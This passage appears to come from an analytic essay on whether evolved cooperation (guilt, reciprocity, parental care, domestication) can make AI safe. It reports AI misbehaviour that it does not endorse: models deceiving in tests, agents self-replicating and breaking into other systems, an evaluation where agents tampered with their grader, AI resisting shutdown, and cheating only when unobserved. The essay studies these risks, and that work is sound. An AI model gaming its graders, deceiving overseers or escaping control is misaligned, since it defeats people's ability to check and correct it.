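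The formula also shows that a dislike of inequality can lead to spite. With α = 0.6, a player who has 0 while its partner has 5 would give up 1 point to destroy 3 of its partner's, because its satisfaction rises from −3 to −2.8. A player can also dislike inequality without caring about others. In the donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who starts level with its partner will not help someone who can't help it in return, since helping puts it behind. If it starts 10 points ahead, helping narrows the gap by 4, and any β above one quarter is enough to make it help. This willingness to help when ahead would be useful in a very capable AI that measured its advantage over people correctly, though the formula doesn't specify what should count as an advantage.

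Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave such preferences to learning agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). The agents learned by reinforcement in two small grid worlds. In the first, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a river. In the second, apples grew back only if the agents left enough of them unpicked. The researchers subtracted penalties for envy and guilt from each agent's reward. They calculated these from running averages of recent rewards, because agents rarely earned anything at the same moment. Guilt helped most in the first world, where an agent that ate while others cleaned now lost reward. Envy helped most in the second, where envious agents used a penalty beam against those that took too much. The work showed that a term borrowed from human psychology can help agents learn to cooperate where self-interest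 had failed. However, agents without a guilt term can still exploit agents that have one, and in these experiments the designers chose which agents had it.

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and a colleague modelled agents of different kinds playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nobody chooses which kinds spread; the more successful ones do. Each guilt-prone agent counts its own defections. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent must relieve its guilt by giving up some payoff, as a person might by apologizing or making amends, and it may then change its behaviour.

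Guilt that took no account of the partner died out. A simplified case with the payoffs above shows why. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, and a guilt-prone agent defects once, pays g to relieve its guilt and then cooperates. Against a guiltless defector, it earns 1 − g in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the defector earns 46. Now suppose the agent feels guilty only towards partners who show guilt for their own defections. Against a guiltless partner, it keeps defecting, and both earn 10. When two such agents meet, each pays g once and then cooperates, earning 28 − g. This is more than 10 if g is below 18, so agents with this conditional guilt can do well among guiltless ones once there are enough of them to meet one another.

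In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), Theodor Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han placed such agents on networks. Clusters of guilt-prone agents protected one another, and even unconditional guilt, which doesn't depend on the partner, could survive. But in a freely mixing population, selection favours only conditional guilt. This would lead an agent to make amends to people who can show remorse, but would not protect anyone the agent thinks feels no guilt. A designer could install unconditional guilt, but would then have to protect the agent from competitors that lacked it.

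### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent whose concern for others depends on what it infers about their motives. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its satisfaction is its own payoff plus everyone else's payoffs, each multiplied by the probability it assigns to that player's being a Bayesian Reciprocator too:

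Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is another player's, and Bᵢⱼ is agent i's belief that player j shares its values. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent helps when 3B > 1, or when B is above one third. Nowak's rules also compare a quantity with c/b, but that quantity is a fact about the world, such as the chance of another meeting. The Reciprocator uses a belief about someone's character, so it can respond sensibly in a game it has never played.

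The agent starts with B = 0.5, divides the rest of its belief between selfish players and unconditional altruists, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose that mistakes happen one time in forty and a stranger called Alice refuses to help. A Reciprocator or an altruist would refuse only by mistake, so B falls to about 5 per cent and the agent stops helping her. But if the agent had just refused to help Alice, a Reciprocator in her position would have had good reason to refuse, so B would rise to about 66 per cent. Tit-for-tat treats both refusals the same, because it reacts only to the other player's last move.

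The researchers tested the agent in evolutionary simulations with ten players, in games whose costs, benefits and available actions changed every time. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair played at least three games, while selfish players won when pairs played fewer. With nine games per pair, Reciprocators held their lead until nearly 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. They also did well when no pair met twice, as long as players could observe enough of one another's actions. They were less robust to misperception, and selfish players took over when observers misread about 7.5 per cent of actions.

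In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator beat tit-for-tat and several more forgiving strategies under nearly all the conditions tested, and it tolerated two to three times as many mistakes as they did. In the changing games, it also beat a player that tried to keep payoffs equal.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it takes to be like itself. An unconditional altruist has different values from a Reciprocator, so once the agent has identified an altruist, it gives that person's welfare no weight and would exploit them. People who wanted protection from such an AI would have to convince it that they shared its exact form of conditional concern, which a baby or an unconscious patient could not do.

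The researchers argue that nobody can fake being a Reciprocator without behaving like one. That holds in their simulations, where each player's motives are fixed. But a patient schemer could behave like a Reciprocator until the stakes were high enough to make betrayal worthwhile, and the agent's hypotheses didn't include such a player.

### Attempts on language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi tried to put moral feelings into a language model through its reward. They used a small version of Google's open model Gemma 2, with about two billion parameters, and had it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward penalized the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and was otherwise neutral. Another was the sum of both players' payoffs, which, as in the donation game, favours cooperating with everyone,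 including partners who always defect.

The model learned these policies, and moral rewards could also undo a selfish strategy it had learned in earlier training. Some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. Anyone can read an explicit reward and object to it, whereas the values behind thousands of human ratings are hard to see. But a two-choice game is a weak test of whether a model has acquired a concern or only a habit.

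In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana, Berg and colleagues worked on a model's internal activity instead of its reward. They were inspired by neuroscience studies that found more overlap between the brain's responses to one's own experiences and to other people's in unusually altruistic people, and less in people with psychopathic traits. The researchers gave a model pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. They measured how much the model's internal activity at one layer differed between the two cases, and adjusted the model to reduce that difference.

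In the test, the model and Bob both want the more valuable of two objects, but only the model knows where it is. Bob asks the model where to find it, and sending him to the less valuable object counts as deception. The researchers also tried two less similar stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
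|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob almost every time in the two new stories. Training changed the larger models much more than the smallest one, which still lied in nearly every treasure hunt. Training hardly reduced general ability. On a standard conversation test scored out of ten, Gemma's score fell from 8.8 to 8.4 and Mistral's did not fall.

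These are large effects from about an hour of training, but they may not reflect honesty. A model that wants an object and has to suggest a room to itself will name the room with the object in it. Training it to process Bob's case in the same way could teach it to name that room for Bob too. Carauleanu and colleagues partly addressed this with a story in which Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places. Asked where Bob thought it was, two of the models still answered correctly every time and the third did so 95 per cent of the time, so they could still distinguish Bob from themselves. These one-choice stories can't show whether the models would tell Bob an inconvenient truth in a long and realistic task. Overlap also doesn't guarantee kindness. As Byrnes observed, someone who vividly imagines another person's pain may comfort them or may look away.

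### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal of this kind at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. Hinton expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and to gain more control. He thinks that trying to keep such machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The only example he could give of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, and in his analogy AI will be the mother and humans the baby (Fortune, 2025).

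Parental care is a good example in one respect, because it is the one common case in which evolution made the strong serve the weak without repayment. Reciprocity, reputation and partner choice all require the weaker party to have something to offer or somewhere else to go, and a newborn has neither. Parental care could evolve anyway because a mother shares half her genes with her child, but an AI has no genetic tie to us.

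Defenders of the copying approach can reasonably answer that the feeling can be triggered without kinship. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that have killed the warblers' own young, and people love adopted children and kittens. The mechanism needed relatedness to evolve, but it responds to cues such as a face or a cry, which designers could in principle supply. Byrnes suggests something like this for sympathy, with detectors for human faces and speech that would direct an AI's concern towards people. The weakness, as the cuckoo shows, is that anything that produces the right cues gets the care.

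Real maternal care is also less reliable than the ideal. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented that mothers in many societies abandoned infants they had little hope of raising. Mothers who do care for their children often favour them over everyone else's, and will fight for them. An AI this devoted to one user, company or country might endanger all the others. Hinton acknowledged that he did not know how to build the maternal instinct into AI.

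Other researchers objected to the goal. Shear, who spoke at the same conference, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values in it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered Hinton's proposal a simpler version of his own, which is to design AI systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within built-in limits such as submission to humans and empathy. Hinton, however, expects submission to fail. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. The comparison with a mother and baby illustrates her concern about agency, since a baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides what it eats and where it goes.

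## The case that human selection will domesticate AI

People have bred dogs that are fond of them without knowing how affection works in the brain. They let friendly dogs have puppies and got rid of dogs that bit. Developers who can't write a formula for sympathy might similarly get cooperative AI by keeping the systems that behave well and discarding the rest. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this comparison in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI.

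### Blind and guided selection

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. Wherever all three hold, natural selection occurs, in computers as well as in living things. AI seems to meet them, since companies offer many different models, unsuccessful ones disappear, and new versions inherit much from old ones. Boudry and Friederich accept this but think it proves little, because dogs bred by humans meet the same conditions.

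Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what determines which variants reproduce. In the wild, animals that seize food and fight off rivals often leave more young. When people breed dogs, the owner chooses which ones reproduce, and a dog that attacks people usually dies or never breeds. Both processes count as natural selection on Lewontin's definition, but they favour opposite temperaments. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that AI evolves, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

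They borrow a more detailed way of comparing evolving populations from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. His "Darwinian spaces" place each population along several scales, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how far success depends on their own traits rather than on luck. Some cases are only marginally Darwinian. Empires grow and shrink but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses reproduce but don't mutate.

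AI development is also far from the standard case. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, while biological evolution mostly works through small genetic changes. Companies copy one another's ideas, so lineages mix. Above all, developers use foresight, both when they propose changes they expect to work and when they decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the second use more important, since even random changes could lead to docile systems if people kept only the docile ones.

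Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of what life is. Organisms must constantly rebuild themselves or die, and selection has given them drives that keep them alive. A language model produces text for someone else and takes its goals from the user's prompt, so Heylighen thinks it has no drive to survive or dominate. But he also thinks models absorb human values from human writing, which depicts many people who want to survive and dominate. A model could learn to act like them without selection for selfishness. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, calls such behaviour the mere appearance of deception, though he grants that the appearance can be worrying enough.

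An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness evolved. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but an AI could become selfish in some other way, such as through a badly chosen reward in training, and then hide it. Boudry and Friederich also warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill.

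### Competition between companies

Even if every developer wants obedient AI, competition might force them to build something else. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand over more decisions to the most competitive systems, and he expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich reply that two risky industries, aviation and nuclear power, became safer despite competition. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers care about safety and a disaster can ruin a company. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, even counting accidents, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

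These examples show that competition doesn't have to make products more dangerous, but they don't show that competition made them safe. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a popular version of the argument, gives most of the credit for nuclear power's improving safety record to public fear of radiation, which led to strict rules. Plane crashes are public and kill customers, while AI may harm people who never chose to use it. Cigarettes are a less encouraging precedent, because people designed them deliberately and they still harmed smokers. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* mentions that tobacco companies made them as addictive as possible, and rightly attributes the harm to the pursuit of profit rather than blind evolution.

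Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. Engineers know how a reactor can fail, for example by losing its coolant, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list its possible failures in advance. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than the inner workings of large neural networks. Breeders had the second problem too, since they worked for millennia without knowing about genes. Sometimes this went badly, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

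### A formal model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model, although such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. Cowen wanted any such model to include two simple facts. People will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and few people want a ruthless assistant. People can also set terms for an AI's work, as employers do, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

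Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) offers such a model, which supports Cowen only under certain conditions. It follows lineages of AI, each made up of many running copies, or instances, of related systems. An aligned instance spends some of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. Making people richer or more numerous doesn't give the aligned lineage an advantage, because self-directed lineages can benefit too. But instances of one lineage share software and hardware, so a single fault can disable them all. The aligned lineage gains its advantage then, because people can choose which lineages to restore.

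A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. In 90 per cent of generations, a self-directed instance leaves three copies and an aligned one leaves two. In the other 10 per cent, a shared failure wipes out everything that people don't restore. They restore only aligned instances, which leave one copy each. If a fraction f of a lineage is aligned, the lineage multiplies by 3 − f in a normal generation and by f in a failure. Growth compounds, so over the long run selection favours the value of f that maximizes

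0.9 log(3 − f) + 0.1 log f

This value is 0.3. A lineage with no aligned instances grows fastest at first, but the first failure destroys it.

Suppose AI systems learn to restore themselves, so that after a failure every instance leaves r copies without human help. The last term becomes 0.1 log(f + r), and the best value of f falls to 0.3 − 0.9r. This reaches zero when r is one third, and from then on selection favours no alignment. If AI can't restore itself but people are careless about what they restore, alignment disappears once a self-directed instance gets a quarter as much help as an aligned one.

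Lo and Zhao find both of these thresholds in their more general model. They also find that people may stop being careful, because checking AI systems takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Even when selection favours some alignment, it may not favour enough alignment for humans to survive. So domestication works in the model only while people can recognize good behaviour and AI still needs their help.

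### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich set a similar limit on their argument. Domesticated animals go feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates. An AI would go feral if it copied itself without supervision and competed with other AIs for computing power and money. If the copies varied, blind selection could produce the selfish systems that Hendrycks fears. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose.

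AI that helps to build its successors can still be domesticated if it only proposes changes, because it then supplies variation while people do the selecting. If it also writes the tests and judges the results, people may keep formal control over releases without making the choices that matter. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI directing its own evolution would select with foresight rather than blindly. But foresight alone would not ensure docility. Dogs became docile under breeders who wanted docility, and an AI choosing its own successor might select for something else.

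In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Tierra, an early example of an ecosystem, was a closed digital world where small programs competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them.

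They think some current methods are moving closer to this, mainly citing the Darwin Gödel Machine. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. Agents that program better get more chances to produce descendants, and their skill helps them do so. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests. He is right, but the tests measure only programming, so they don't select for docility, just as breeding greyhounds only for speed doesn't select against biting.

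*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal by Rana and Singh (2026), lists five properties that together could turn an AI system into an evolving lineage. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) and Lo and Zhao's account of an evaluation at OpenAI provide evidence for several of these properties.

| Property | Recent example | Source |
|---|---|---|
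| Copying itself | AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and some have broken into other computers to do so | Müller and colleagues |
| Keeping changes | An agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory as it works | Rana and Singh |
| Producing variation | A language model rewrites coding agents | Boudry |
| Facing selection | Benchmarks, sales and user engagement reward some versions over others | Rana and Singh |
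| Reaching the outside world | About 700 agents took part in an intrusion into another company's systems | Lo and Zhao |

The intrusion happened in 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and many helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that agents can get out of a test while still under a developer's control. Breaking into a company is not reproduction, but a feral AI would need the same skills to find computers to run on. The examples in the table come from different systems, and none is a population living and evolving on its own. Rana and Singh would make such a population harder to establish by forbidding agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

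The two sides disagree about what would happen after an AI escapes. Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, in which docile AIs would help hunt down the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. His hope depends on whether the docile AIs are capable enough and stay docile. In the meantime, like his critics, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

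### How far AI resembles a dog

A company that keeps its model's weights (the numerical values that training adjusts) private controls the model's reproduction at least as well as any dog breeder controls a dog's, unless someone steals the weights. If the weights are open, anyone can copy and modify the model, which Müller and his co-authors think looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that dogs and crops always had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that all AIs will evolve in the same bad direction. However, a single AI lineage that escapes human control might be enough to cause serious harm.

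Control over reproduction may also matter less than the comparison assumes. Between 76 and 83 per cent of dogs live outside direct human control, according to Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*. The ancestors of chickens began living near people because rice farming attracted them, and people didn't start eating them until more than 500 years later. Lord and colleagues therefore call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside an environment that people have made. AI is domestic by this definition today, since it depends on power stations and data centres that people run. It would stop being domestic once it could maintain that infrastructure itself, which is also when human help would lose its value in Lo and Zhao's model.

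Breeders can watch a dog for years, with children, strangers and other dogs, before deciding whether to breed from it. Developers have much less time before release, and users then put the model into situations that no test covered. Müller and colleagues argue that such testing judges only outward behaviour and can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that breeders also judged only by what they could see. But an unnoticed fault in a model is present in every copy, so it can endanger many more people than a fault in one dog. Developers do have some advantages over breeders, because they can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times, change one detail, and measure its internal activity. However, a model, unlike a dog, may recognize that it is being tested.

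The comparison is weakest on ability. Domestication often leaves a species less able to survive without people. Maize, for example, can no longer scatter its own seeds. Breeders could accept such losses because they wanted food, wool or company. AI developers want systems that can plan, write software and work for long periods without help, and a feral AI would need the same abilities. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports the *PNAS* team's view that selecting for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry objects that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. This supports his claim that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. But a chess program's skill is useless outside chess, so the example is weak evidence about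 what would happen if a more general system did acquire such a desire.

Thousands of years of breeding haven't removed farm animals' wish to survive. Boudry notes that cattle and sheep still kick and cry out in distress, and that farmers have to stun them or kill them instantly to prevent a fierce fight. He wants AI that never resists being switched off. If developers fall short of that, as breeders did, the AI will be much better than a cow at working out that it is about to be switched off.

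## The case that evolved cooperation is an unsafe model

Dan Hendrycks, whose *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) prompted Boudry and Friederich's reply, doubts that the pressures that made people cooperate with one another would make AI cooperate with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think human kindness was an accident that a different kind of mind would be unlikely to repeat. Another objection is that evolved cooperation has faults so serious that nobody should want to copy it. A designer can't know in advance whether to prepare for the copying to fail or for it to succeed and reproduce those faults.

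### Partners with nothing to offer

Hendrycks argues from two premises. He expects competition to make natural selection a powerful force in AI development, because companies and armies that hand decisions to the most effective systems will beat those that keep stopping to check them. He also thinks selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require malice. For example, male lions kill cubs fathered by their rivals because a lioness without cubs mates again sooner, and these killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths.

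He imagines some companies telling their AI never to break the law, and less scrupulous ones telling it not to get caught. The two AIs would behave alike most of the time, but the second could also commit a crime when it was safe and profitable. Rivals who saw only the results would copy the second. Governments might knowingly take such risks. In another example, a country at war sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its autonomous weapons if it deploys them, but is certain to lose the war if it holds them back while its enemy does not.

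Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became much stronger, but its moves are much harder to explain. The comparison supports his first premise better than his second. Developers gave up transparency for performance, but AlphaZero is no more selfish than Deep Blue, and Boudry and Friederich expect AI to stay docile as long as people do the selecting.

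Selection does sometimes produce cooperation, so Hendrycks examines the main routes and asks whether they would extend from AIs to people. Direct reciprocity would do so only while people had something the AI wanted. Suppose people's help is worth h to an AI, and helping them in return costs it c = 1. By the same algebra as in the donation game, the AI does better by returning their help than by taking it once and giving nothing back only if

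wh > c

A one-in-three chance of another round is enough when h is 3, but the chance must be above 80 per cent when h is 1.25, and no chance is high enough when h is 1 or less. Hendrycks compares our position to that of ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because ravens have so little to give back.

Reputation has the same weakness, because an AI needs a good reputation only among those whose help it wants. Farmers, for example, can slaughter pigs without losing the trust of other farmers. Similarly, if an AI wants help mostly from other AIs, its treatment of people will affect its reputation only if those AIs care how people are treated.

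Kinship and group competition could turn AIs against us. Copies of one model are at least as alike as the cells of a body, so the kinship rule would favour them helping each other rather than us. Hendrycks points out that we are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Group competition favours groups whose members contribute, so once people contribute nothing, groups made up only of AIs should outcompete mixed ones. It also encourages hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

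Some people hope instead that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right. Hendrycks answers that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, if those truths favour people, and if the AI then acts on them. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each condition, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of all three at about half. The second condition may not hold, because an AI trying to maximize total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

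Hendrycks does think some evolved behavior could be a useful model. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has described how weaker members of human groups band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, and Hendrycks thinks a coalition of AIs might restrain a power-seeking AI in the same way. The coalition would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined. It would also require AIs to cooperate closely with one another, so it could turn on people.

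### Care that outlasts its cause

Hendrycks's argument is about what selection would favour, which is not always what an animal or a person does. A commenter on his paper, drawing on the philosopher Richard Joyce, pointed out that a psychological mechanism can be an adaptation even when some of the behaviour it produces isn't adaptive.

The commenter suggested two ways this might protect people. An AI could learn to care about us while we still have something to offer and go on caring afterwards. Or it could learn to care about other AIs broadly enough to include us, as human sympathy extends to animals that can never repay it. Factory farming looks like a counterexample, but the commenter replied that Hendrycks's analysis can't easily explain why some people campaign against it. The commenter's argument is the best reply to Hendrycks because it is compatible with everything he says about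 reciprocity. An AI that gave our benefit enough weight s in its own goals would go on helping even if w and h both fell to zero.

People have motives that no longer serve the function for which they evolved. In a comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment*, a forum post about why people's goals have stayed fairly stable, one reader gives the example of sperm donation. A man can father hundreds of children this way with little effort or expense. Most men have one or two children, so they pass up a gain of more than 10,000 per cent in the only thing that natural selection rewards. The example should reassure AI developers that motives can survive a great change in circumstances, but it should also worry them, because those motives may not be the ones that the process that shaped them was rewarding.

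How long care survives also depends on generations, not years. The same commenter mentions that the strongest selection yet found in human evolution, for digesting milk in adulthood, gave carriers an advantage of about 5 per cent. In a simple model, a variant with that advantage spreads from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 190 generations, or nearly 5,000 years for people. If uncaring AIs had the same advantage and produced a new generation every day, they would take about six months. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually last minutes. But uncaring variants can spread this way only if they arise and nobody stops them, so the reply is much stronger for an AI whose copying people still control.

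### Kindness as an accident

Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) argues against the hope that an AI raised among other agents, and rewarded for getting on with them, will come to care about them. There is some evidence for that hope. People are good at spotting partners who don't really care about them, and sociopaths have not taken over the human population. Soares accepts that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children. But he points out that caring about allies isn't the only way to win them. An agent could also build a long record of honesty, make its thinking easy to inspect, or merge with its allies completely, which people can't do but AI systems might.

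Even an AI that adopted some of its partners' goals might do so in an unfamiliar way. It would need some level of patience, some way to recognize fakers, and some rule for how much of another's goals to adopt. Human kindness involves particular versions of these, and Soares expects a very different mind to have different ones. We have learned to watch for the ways power corrupts people, but an AI might have a different weakness that nobody knew to guard against.

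In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at how empathy arose. *Human Values Are Contingent*, one of the supplements, suggests that our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models. This imitation was not completely separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it must build its model of us from scratch, and it can predict our pain without anything like wincing. The self-other overlap training that Carauleanu and colleagues tested is an attempt to create this missing connection.

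*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement, addresses plans like Softmax's. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Our ancestors also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work this out. Genes that made them real friends were therefore a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's values during training, has much more space to work with. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of these values, which take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. A network that size could store many separate rules for when to be friendly.

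Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that gradient descent would produce something different from human kindness even in a perfect copy of our ancestors' environment. They doubt that even evolution would produce human kindness again if it restarted from jellyfish. But a network's storage space only limits what it can learn, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also favours simpler solutions, though less strongly than natural selection does. Researchers would have to test whether caring about partners is a simpler solution for a network than caring about them only when doing so benefits the network.

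Soares's last worry is that an AI may examine its own motives and change them. Suppose it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it noticed this, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it could decide that the kindness was a quirk and remove it. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will fix whatever it regards as a flaw. They compare it to a serial killer, who may only become more dangerous as he becomes more intelligent and disciplined.

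### Replies from human history and human writing

The contingency argument is much stronger against recreating evolution than against copying its results. In a reply to Soares in the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*, Byrnes agreed that a blind, evolution-like search among AI agents is a bad way to get kind ones. He thinks designers can instead learn how the innate drives behind kindness work in people and adapt them. Another commenter observed, in the discussion of human alignment, that the Wright brothers learned to fly by studying birds rather than re-evolving them. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), argues that the way people form values is not that complex, and he studies how to guide a similar process in AI.

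Human history is also somewhat encouraging, because people have become far more powerful than their ancestors and still love their children and help strangers. Economist Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that a mind's training tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. If that were true without qualification, the survival of parental love in modern cities would be a remarkable coincidence.

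The objectors can answer that people's tools have changed but their brains haven't. Until recently nobody could rewrite their own motives, so human kindness has never been tested the way a self-modifying AI's would be. A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* replied that an agent that valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid changes it expected to remove its altruism. That seems right, but it leaves a dangerous period when an AI has picked up some kindness and doesn't yet endorse it.

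Most people also treat weaker creatures much worse than they treat one another. In the discussion of human alignment, one commenter reasoned that if one person in n is kind enough to trust with great power, finding that person takes as much selection as log₂ n yes-or-no choices. Another commenter thought that perhaps only one person in a billion could reliably avoid abusing weaker beings. That is still only about 30 choices, which suggests that human learning already comes fairly close to what we would want from AI. But this assumes that somebody can measure kindness towards the powerless, and a person who passes every test while weak may still abuse others after gaining power.

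In the supplement *If AIs are trained on human data...*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding kindness doesn't do much to make a language model kind. They accept that a model already has a concept of kindness when developers first reward it for being kind, whereas natural selection could not make our ancestors want to maximize their reproductive success because they had no such concept. But a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and they think it can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. They also cite chatbots that seem to keep psychotic users psychotic as a sign that something much stranger than human concern drives these systems.

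*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes a more modest claim by Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback. He finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice to us, as people are somewhat nice to animals. A little kindness might be enough if sparing us took few of the AI's resources. An AI with s equal to one in a million would help only when people gained more than a million times what it gave up, but for an AI with the resources of a whole solar system, leaving us the Earth might meet that condition. One critic replied that Christiano overestimates how kind people are, since humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and an AI that learned from human writing could resemble either.

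Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that strange motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals with extreme intensity. But he thinks developers don't need to build that kind of AI, and that the systems which matter most for safety research will have more moderate abilities. This makes an exact copy of human kindness less necessary. Someone also has to stop competitors from building the more dangerous kind, though, and Hendrycks doubts anyone will.

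### Faults in the template

Even if designers overcome these difficulties and give an AI the kind of cooperation that evolved in people, the AI will have learned from a species that often cheats in private. Boehm notes that predatory people usually don't dare to act on their inclinations. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because someone who misbehaves only when it is safe gives others little to punish.

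The same logic would make many tests of AI unreliable. If a partnership is worth 20 to an agent and refusing to help saves it 1, the agent gains by cheating whenever the chance of getting caught and losing the partnership is below 5 per cent. An agent that follows this rule will never cheat in a test it knows developers are watching. Hendrycks compares such an agent to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but selection could produce a similar result in AI without anyone intending it.

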